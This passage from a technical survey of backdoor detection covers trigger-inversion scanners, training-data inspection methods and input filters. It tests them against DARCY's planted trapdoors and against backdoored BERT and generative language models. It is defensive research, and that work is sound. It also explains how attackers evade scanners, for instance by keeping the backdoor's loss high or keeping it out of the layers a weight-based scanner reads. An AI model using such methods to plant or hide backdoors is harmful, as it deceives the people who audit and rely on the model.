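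A bigger concern is that most of the models in these tests were small recurrent networks. When Shen and colleagues ran T-Miner on larger transformer models, the family that includes BERT, it was right about only 50% to 52% of them, roughly as good as guessing. T-Miner might therefore miss DARCY's trapdoors in BERT even if it finds them in a recurrent network.

### Searching over mixtures of words

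Shen and colleagues search over mixtures of words and gradually force each mixture to become a single word. They call the method dynamic bound-scaling. Each position in the trigger starts as a weighted average of every word's embedding. The weight of word j is

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ / λ) / Σ exp(wₖ / λ)

where the search adjusts the values w, and λ is a number called the temperature. A lower temperature gives more of the weight to the leading word. With two words whose values are 2 and 1, the first gets 62% of the weight at a temperature of 2, 73% at 1 and 99% at 0.2.

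The scanner begins with a high temperature because starting with a very low one would nearly always leave the search stuck on a real word that doesn't work. It halves the temperature whenever the mixture's loss is low. If the loss becomes too high, it raises the temperature again and adds random noise to the values. This works because a planted trigger has a low loss at every temperature, so a high loss indicates a false lead.

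The scanner repeats the search for each label and takes the lowest loss. If that loss is below a threshold, it classifies the model as infected. Shen and colleagues set the threshold using a quarter of the training models, knowing which of them were infected. The scanner compares labels with each other only to name the target, so additional infected labels don't make the first harder to detect. It should therefore correctly classify a model with a trapdoor on every label, as long as clean models of the same kind have clearly higher losses. Such a difference in loss is doubtful for small CNNs, because natural triggers work so well on them.

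The models came from the US research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, and about half of them had backdoors. On the test sets, the scanner was right about 95.4% of the sentiment classifiers, 91.6% of the models that pick out names in text and 90.5% of the models that answer questions. Shen and colleagues also used the search by Wallace and colleagues as a scanner, and it was right in 78.3% to 89.7% of cases. These figures pool all the backdoored models, so they don't show how the number of infected labels affects a scan's result.

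Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who kept the backdoor's loss from becoming very low during training. When this reduced the scanner's accuracy on sentiment models to 65%, the trigger worked only 53% of the time. An owner who tried to hide trapdoors this way would face a similar trade-off, because a trapdoor with a higher loss is less likely to attract attacks.

### Keeping ordinary opinion words out of the search

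Even a search that returns real words may not return the trigger's words. *CSO-LLM* took a film-review model with the planted trigger "Tell me seriously" and ranked every individual word by how strongly it moved negative reviews to positive. "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th.

The remedy is the one that Yang and colleagues use for wings and antlers, which is to penalise a label's natural features. For each label, the scanner looks for the phrase that minimises

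−margin + λ · similarity

The margin is the probability of the tested label minus the probability of the text's true label, averaged over about 50 texts per label. The similarity compares the direction in which the phrase moves a text's features inside the network with the direction that would move them to match a real text with the tested label. Words like "effective" make a negative review look more like a real positive one, so they score badly. With the penalty, "effective" dropped to 2,354th and "seriously" rose to second. The scanner builds longer phrases by adding words to the 20 best candidates.

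The decision rule depends on the number of labels. With five or more, the scanner tests whether the largest margin is an outlier, so it has the same weakness as Neural Cleanse when most labels are infected. With fewer than five, it reports a backdoor if the largest margin exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.9. All four of DARCY's datasets have fewer than five labels, so the scanner would use the second rule, which doesn't compare labels.

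*CSO-LLM* compares the method with several older scanners, including dynamic bound-scaling. PICCOLO, from 2022, searches directly among embeddings. CLIBE, from 2025, works on a model's internal activations and needs clean models to set its threshold. The table shows results for SST film reviews and for Yahoo questions sorted into seven topics. Each test used ten backdoored models, and a detection counted only if the scanner named the right label. The ranges cover different triggers and ways of planting them.

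| Scanner | SST: found, of 10 | SST: clean models flagged, of 10 | Yahoo: found, of 10 | Yahoo: clean models flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, searching words | 9–10 | 0 | 9–10 | 1 |
| CSO, searching embeddings | 7–10 | 1 | 8–10 | 2 |
| PICCOLO | 4–9 | 0 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 1–5 | 7 | 2–5 | 9 |
| CLIBE | 0–2 | 10 | 0–2 | 10 |

The older scanners did much worse here than the results of Shen and colleagues suggest. This may be partly because the new method's developers ran the comparison, and ran it on language models that the older scanners weren't designed for. CLIBE flagged every clean model, which looks more like a threshold unsuited to these models than a useless method. Searching words is also slow, taking 1,400 minutes per small language model, compared with 20 minutes for searching embeddings.

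Every backdoor in these tests had a single target label. DARCY's fidelity criterion might also make its trapdoors difficult to find. In a classifier with two labels, a word that pushes texts away from "negative" usually pushes them towards "positive", and the penalty is meant to exclude such words. The scanner still found the planted trigger "magnificent" in eight or ten of ten models, depending on the version, but it never found "fabulous magnificent". A neutral trapdoor such as "queen gambit" should be easier to find than one that reads like praise.

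### Scanners for models that write text

Recent work has moved on to language models that write whole answers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites a scanner for these models, BAIT, whose title describes its approach as "inverting attack target". This means looking for the answer the attacker wants instead of the phrase that produces it. This helps much less with a classifier, because its only possible answers are its labels.

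Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, from 2026, relies on a language model's tendency to memorise its training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines its steps. The scanner gets the model to reproduce examples that an attacker planted, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence one another. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, and it doesn't compare labels. In a test with six models that had learned to write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

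The approach fails if the model rarely reproduces the planted examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. DARCY's classifiers output only labels, so this scanner would have no generated text to examine.

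Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers the trigger from a language model's weights without running the model. The method ranks the whole vocabulary and puts one of the trigger's words first. It needs no clean texts or collection of infected models. However, an attacker who knows which layers the scanner reads can keep the backdoor out of them. In Khilar's tests, this reduced recovery to none of 16 models, and the attack still worked every time in the eight models where Khilar filled those layers with random noise. The method compares words, not labels, so many infected labels would not disrupt the comparison. But DARCY plants several trapdoor words for each label, and a method that names only the top candidate would reveal just one of them.

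Someone who wants a clean copy of the model can also repair it without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a large language model writes candidate triggers for a BERT classifier, and further training teaches the classifier to give the correct label when they appear. This is the text equivalent of repairing every label of an image classifier.

### The attack as a scanner

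The closest anyone has come to scanning a DARCY model is an attack that runs the universal trigger search ten times to collect trapdoors. Le and colleagues designed the trapdoors so that this search would end on them, but it recovers only some. Even from random starting words, the search usually ended on the same few trapdoors, however many the owner had planted. On the CNN, it found a smaller share of the trapdoors when the owner had chosen them by DARCY's criteria than when she had chosen them at random.

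To judge whether a model contains trapdoors, a scanner would need to find only a few, provided it could recognise them as planted. The search also finds working phrases in clean models, so finding one doesn't show that a model has trapdoors. Testing the phrases on a clean classifier for the same task could help distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Wallace and colleagues found that natural triggers often transfer between models, whereas "queen gambit" should have little effect on a classifier that hasn't been trained to respond to it. The test would work less well for trapdoor words already associated with the label they protect, because a clean model would respond to those too.

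## Detectors that need the training data or the incoming inputs

The scanners described so far have to search for the trigger. Someone with the training set may not need to, because it still contains the marked examples that planted the trigger. Whoever operates a model also receives the trigger each time an attacker uses it. They then have to pick out the training examples or inputs that carry the trigger.

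Qiu and colleagues call this data inspection, as opposed to model inspection. Inspecting a model often takes more expertise or computing power, but the user does it only once, whereas they must keep inspecting live inputs for as long as the model is in use.

Several of these detectors examine each label's examples separately, so they do not need most labels to be clean. Instead, they usually need most of the examples within a label to be clean, which may or may not be true for a model with all-label trapdoors.

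### Finding a trigger word in the training set

*Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) presents BKI, a method that looks for words with an unusually strong effect on an LSTM classifier. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. The classifier chooses a label from the final hidden state.

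BKI gives the i-th word of a text the score

f = ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖h − h′‖

where hᵢ is the hidden state after that word, h is the final state, and h′ is the final state when the word is deleted from the text. The bars stand for the largest change in any single number on the list. A word scores highly if it changes the state when the network reads it and if the final state would be different without it.

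The five highest-scoring words in each text become its keywords. BKI collects the keywords from the whole training set and makes one entry for each combination of a keyword and a label, with the number of texts N and the average score. It then ranks the entries by

g = (average score) · log₁₀ N · log₁₀(s / N)

with s = (0.1 · n)² for a training set of n texts. For a given average score, g is highest when the keyword comes from a tenth of the training set. The formula plays down very common words, and a keyword from a single text gets a g of exactly 0. BKI takes the top entry as the trigger word, deletes every text that has this word among its keywords, and retrains the classifier on the rest.

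As an example of how this works on trapdoors, suppose the owner has 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive. She copies 10% of the negative reviews, adds "queen gambit" to each copy and labels the copies positive. She also copies 10% of the positive reviews, adds "marble ferry" to each copy and labels those copies negative. The training set now has 11,000 texts, 500 of them with each phrase. The scores in this table are invented, and g is calculated with the formula.

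| Keyword | Label | Texts | Average score | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gambit | Positive | 500 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| ferry | Negative | 500 | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| terrible | Negative | 1,500 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| zeppelin | Positive | 2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

BKI picks "gambit" and removes all 500 copies with "queen gambit". It leaves the copies with "marble ferry" in place, so the retrained classifier learns that trapdoor again.

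This is because Chen and Dai assume the attacker plants only one backdoor. The ranking does not depend on that assumption, because it compares words with other words, and trapdoor words are a tiny part of the vocabulary even if every label has a trapdoor. Running BKI again on the remaining texts should therefore find "ferry". With DARCY's five trapdoor words for each of four labels, finding them all could take up to 20 rounds if the owner adds each word to different texts.

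Running BKI repeatedly would require a stopping rule, because it flags a suspect word in any training set, even a clean one. On four clean training sets, it removed between 0.92% and 6.91% of the texts, and accuracy after retraining fell by up to 3.1 percentage points. In the example, the drop in g from 10.0 to 5.5 would be a reasonable place to stop, but nobody seems to have tested such a rule.

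### How well keyword identification works

Chen and Dai planted six trigger sentences, such as "no cross, no crown", in each of four datasets with two to 20 labels. The stamped texts amounted to 2% to 4% of the clean ones. BKI removed at least 91% of the stamped texts in all 24 cases, and at least 90% of the texts it removed were stamped. After retraining, the triggers worked at most 14.7% of the time. The highest rates were for film reviews, where even the clean classifier was wrong about 13% of the time, so very little of the backdoor may have been left.

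A later comparison was much less favourable to BKI. In *ONION*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested it on shorter film-review texts against four attacks, and it lowered the attack success rate by only 9 to 26 percentage points. One test used an LSTM and an inserted sentence, the case BKI was made for, and the success rate fell 13 points from 99.5%.

Text length may explain part of the difference. Chen and Dai's film reviews averaged 231 words, whereas in a single sentence, five keywords are a large share of the words, so many ordinary words enter the ranking. Qi and colleagues' rare-word attack may also have used several interchangeable trigger words, so that the others would still work after the texts containing one of them were removed. That does not explain the result for the inserted sentence, and BKI's good results depend on conditions that the first experiments did not vary.

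### Grouping the examples of each label

For images, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses activations from the network's last hidden layer. The network may label both a clean picture of a 4 and a picture of a 3 stamped with the trigger as 4. It relies on the features of a 4 in the first picture and on the features of a 3 together with the trigger in the second, so the two kinds of picture should produce different activations.

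The method first trains a network on the suspect data. It then records the activations for every training example, sorts the examples by label, compresses each example's activations to ten numbers, and splits the examples of each label into two groups by how similar their activations are.

Chen and colleagues tested this on digits with an all-to-all attack that stamped 10% of the data and infected all ten labels. The grouping put 99.97% of the examples on the correct side. The same procedure applied to the raw pixels was correct for only 58.6%, so the separation comes from the network's own representation. The method still works when every label is infected because it never compares one label with another.

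Stamped pictures for a trapdoor come from every other label, so they might have split into several groups. Chen and colleagues tested a milder version of this. They merged 7, 8 and 9 into one label and added stamped 4s, 5s and 6s to it. Detection accuracy was still 99.9%. They also added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, and the grouping separated these reviews perfectly from the rest.

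The division always produces two groups, even for a clean label, so the user still has to decide whether one of them is stamped. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

- **Relative size.** Clean labels tend to split roughly in half, while a stamped minority forms a small group. The margin can be thin. A poisoned traffic-sign label split 29 to 71, and one clean digit split 30 to 70.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two groups fit the data. It was at most 0.11 for clean labels and usually at least 0.15 for poisoned ones, but two of the ten poisoned labels scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
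- **Reclassification.** The user retrains the network without one group and then classifies that group. If more of its examples get one particular other label than keep their own, the group is probably stamped. The ratio of kept labels to the most common other label was at most 0.13 for stamped groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

Reclassification was the most reliable test, but it requires another round of training. It also shows which class the stamped pictures came from, so the user can correct their labels instead of deleting them. On a digit model with a third of its data poisoned, further training on the corrected pictures lowered the error for every label from 31–35% to at most 1.6%. This took 14 passes through those pictures, compared with 80 passes through the full data to retrain from scratch.

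The trigger's form may matter more than the number of infected labels. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), stamped examples are hard to separate from clean ones when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Faint trapdoor squares are hard to see, but training is meant to make the network respond strongly to them.

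### Looking for the direction that separates them

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, did detect single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, using a different calculation on the network's internal representations. For each label, they subtract the average representation and find the direction v in which the examples vary most. The outlier score of an example x with representation R(x) is

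score = ((R(x) − average) · v)²

If a share ε of a label's examples is stamped, and the averages of the stamped and clean examples differ by Δ, the difference adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance along Δ. When this is large enough, v points roughly along Δ and the stamped examples get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that a threshold exists with less than a share ε of either group on the wrong side of it, provided that

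|Δ|² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. With 5% of the examples stamped, the averages must be about 11σ apart. With 10%, about 8σ is enough.

In one experiment, adding stamped pictures of planes labeled "bird" raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. With 250 stamped pictures, 5% of one label, the backdoor worked about 90% of the time. After Tran and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pictures and retrained the network, the backdoor's success rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

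The user must set an upper limit on the number of stamped pictures per label, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every label. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 pictures from each CIFAR-10 label, or 3,750 in total. If only one label is infected, at least 3,500 of these are clean. If all ten are infected, up to 2,500 are stamped, so removing the same number of pictures does more good. The ten-label case is an inference, because each attack in the experiments had a single target label.

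### When stamped examples fill a label

With all-label trapdoors, the share of stamped examples within a label can become large. Suppose there are K labels with equally many clean examples, and the owner makes each trapdoor by stamping a share r of the examples of all the other labels. For every clean example, a label then receives r(K − 1) stamped ones, so the stamped share is

r(K − 1) / (1 + r(K − 1))

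The table uses r = 10%, the ratio in most of DARCY's tests. The last two columns show how far the stamped examples' average and the clean examples' average each are from the overall average, as a fraction of |Δ|.

| Labels | Stamped share of each label | Distance of stamped examples | Distance of clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
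| 43 | 81% | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Spectral signatures should work with two labels and probably with four. With ten labels, the stamped and clean examples are almost equally far from the average, so their scores are similar. With 43, the clean examples are the outliers and the method would remove them first. The anomaly index fails similarly once half the labels are infected, but spectral signatures depend on which examples are the majority within each label.

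Activation clustering would have similar trouble. The size test would accept groups of 47% and 53% as a clean label, and the silhouette test treats the smaller group as the stamped one. Reclassification doesn't depend on the stamped group being smaller, but it could flag the clean group instead. If the user removes the clean 7s, the network learns the label 7 only from stamped pictures and will probably not recognise ordinary 7s.

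An all-to-all attack does not have this effect because each label receives stamped examples from only one other label. At r = 10%, the stamped share is 9% for any number of labels, which helps explain the near-perfect result on digits.

Shan and colleagues give a ratio of stamped to clean pictures. The share of stamped pictures in each label depends on whether the owner applies that ratio to each trigger or to all the triggers together. If it covers them all together, a ratio of 0.1 also leaves about 9% stamped pictures in each label, and both methods might find them. An owner with many labels has a practical reason to keep the share low, since stamping 10% of the other labels' pictures for each of 43 trapdoors would make the training set about five times as large. Nobody seems to have run either method on the training set of a model with trapdoors on all labels.

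### Without the training set

A buyer of a trained model seldom has its training set. Neither does an attacker studying a model with trapdoors, because the owner made the stamped copies herself. Le and colleagues do not treat BKI as a threat to DARCY, noting that the training data is not always available.

Other data for the same task can't replace the training data or the incoming inputs, because clean examples don't activate a trapdoor, even if the model has one for every label. If the attacker runs BKI on 10,000 new film reviews, "gambit" might be a keyword in one review of a film about chess, which gives it a g of 0. BKI would flag an ordinary word instead. Activation clustering would divide each label's clean examples in two, and spectral signatures would remove the most unusual clean pictures.

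The scanner can add candidate triggers to clean examples herself. *WeDef* (2022) describes a simple version for text called the label flip rate. The scanner inserts one word into 100 clean texts and treats it as a trigger if the model then misclassifies more than 90% of them. She repeats this for every word in the vocabulary.

For the Movie Reviews data that Le and colleagues used, with about 19,000 words, the test needs 1.9 million classifications, which is feasible for a small classifier. Trying every two-word phrase would take about 36 billion. The test should therefore find DARCY's trapdoor words if each works alone, but not if the classifier responds only to the whole phrase. Infecting more labels would not make each one harder to detect, because the 90% threshold is the same for every word. On a fragile classifier, some ordinary words might pass the threshold too.

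Newer detectors of this kind still need data. The closest exception, *Trigger in the Haystack*, recovers planted examples from the model itself, but it works only on models that generate text.

CASCADE, the detector in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), still needs the full training set. It checks the captioned pictures used to train models such as CLIP. An attacker adds a trigger to some pictures and replaces their captions with descriptions of her target. CASCADE uses an existing captioning model to estimate what each caption should mean, then compares this with the actual caption. Pairs that match well pass, and the worst mismatches serve as a sample of poisoned captions. CASCADE treats each remaining pair as poisoned if its caption resembles that sample closely enough.

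With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, CASCADE could catch all of them while flagging 5.79% of the clean pairs, averaged over several attacks. In a million pairs, that means 5,000 poisoned pairs and about 57,600 false alarms, which is acceptable for someone who can discard 6% of the data. The comparison with the sample works because planted captions describe the same object. An attack with many targets would probably weaken that comparison, but the check for mismatches does not depend on the number of targets.

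### Deleting words that do not fit

Qi and colleagues' method, ONION, examines incoming texts and needs neither the training set nor the classifier's weights. It relies on inserted triggers making a text less fluent, as "cf" does in "I really love cf this 3D movie".

ONION measures fluency with GPT-2, an early language model that gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The perplexity of a text with n words is

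perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln(probability of each word))

so an unexpected word raises it. If p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ the perplexity without word i, the word's suspicion score is p₀ − pᵢ. For example, if deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity from 400 to 90, its score is 310. ONION deletes all words with scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the classifier. The user sets the threshold on clean texts, as low as she can without losing accuracy.

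Across three datasets and five attacks, ONION lowered the attack success rate by up to 56 percentage points on average and accuracy by about one point. In a test on a backdoored BERT model that classified film reviews, ONION deleted about three quarters of the rare-word triggers, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 38%. The attack still succeeded on every review where the trigger remained and on 18% of those where ONION had deleted it.

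A whole-sentence trigger is harder to remove. On the same film reviews, its success rate fell only to 76%. *RAP* (2021) explains that adding a natural sentence hardly changes the text's perplexity. More recent attacks avoid odd words, and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that several triggers still had success rates at or near 100% after ONION was applied.

### Whether ONION can detect trapdoors

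Le and colleagues write that ONION is not applicable to detecting trapdoors. They give no reason, but it is probably because the published method cleans texts and does not assess models. With a small change, it can also assess whether each text is poisoned. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) describes a version that treats a text as poisoned if deleting the suspicious words changes its label. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the change in perplexity itself as the score for a text.

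The results from many incoming texts could together show whether a model has a backdoor. If deleting the same word from many texts changes the label from positive to negative, that word is probably a trigger for "positive". The number of infected labels would not matter, since ONION measures fluency without using the labels.

A stronger reason ONION does not help an attacker is that she has no texts containing trapdoors. She could use the universal trigger search to collect candidate phrases and score those, but the search tends to return nonsense whether the weakness is natural or planted. Either kind of phrase could score high, so a high score would not show that the model has trapdoors. Le and colleagues are therefore probably right that ONION would not work as a scanner, although its inability to classify the model itself is not the main obstacle.

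ONION might still help against the attacks that DARCY is meant to catch, because it could delete a nonsense phrase before the text reaches the classifier. Le and colleagues did not include ONION among the five detectors they compared with DARCY. If the owner uses both and ONION deletes the trapdoor words first, the attack fails, but DARCY's detector can no longer detect it.

### Checking whether something overrides the input

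STRIP measures how much the model's answer varies across perturbed copies of an incoming input. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), it uses the entropy of the model's output, which expresses uncertainty. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99% to 1% split has 0.08 bits. Low entropy across the perturbed copies suggests that a trigger is fixing the answer.

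STRIP compares an input with the normal range for clean inputs, so it doesn't require most labels to be clean. It should recognise a trapdoor's trigger even when every label has one, because each trigger overrides the rest of the picture. However, it may miss the faint squares, because laying another picture over the input weakens them further. If the trapdoor stops working on these blended copies, STRIP won't detect it.

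All-to-all attacks should be harder for STRIP to detect, because perturbing a picture with the trigger changes its wrong label much as it changes the label of a clean picture. This is again an inference, but similar checks on incoming pictures were much less effective against All-to-X attacks with many targets.

Text creates another difficulty because STRIP perturbs it by replacing some of its words, and *RAP* points out that one of them may be the trigger. If STRIP replaces 40% of the words at random, a one-word trigger survives in 60% of the copies and a two-word trigger in only 36%. The method in *RAP* instead adds a word, constructed so that it sharply lowers the classifier's confidence on clean texts but has little effect when a trigger is present. In the paper's own sentiment tests, this missed fewer attacks than STRIP or ONION at the same false-alarm rate.

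| Detector | What it needs | What it assumes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKI | The training texts and an LSTM trained on them | A single backdoor, with words that strongly affect the hidden state in many texts | One suspect word and a filtered training set |
| Activation clustering | The training set and a network trained on it | Stamped and clean examples of a label have different activations; two of the three tests also assume that stamped examples are the minority | A suspect group of examples for each infected label |
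| Spectral signatures | The training set, a network trained on it and a limit on stamped examples per label | Stamped examples are a minority within the label and far from the clean average | A filtered training set |
| CASCADE | The training pictures with captions, and pretrained image and text encoders | Planted captions do not match their pictures and resemble one another | A list of suspect pairs |
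| Label flip rate | The model, its vocabulary and about 100 clean texts | One word alone changes the label of over 90% of texts | A list of suspect words |
| ONION | Incoming texts, a language model and some clean texts to set the threshold | The trigger makes a text less fluent | A cleaned text |
| STRIP | Incoming inputs, the model and clean inputs to set the threshold | The trigger fixes the answer despite other changes to the input | A verdict on each input |
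| RAP | Incoming texts, the model and a specially constructed word | The added word lowers confidence only when no trigger is present | A verdict on each text |
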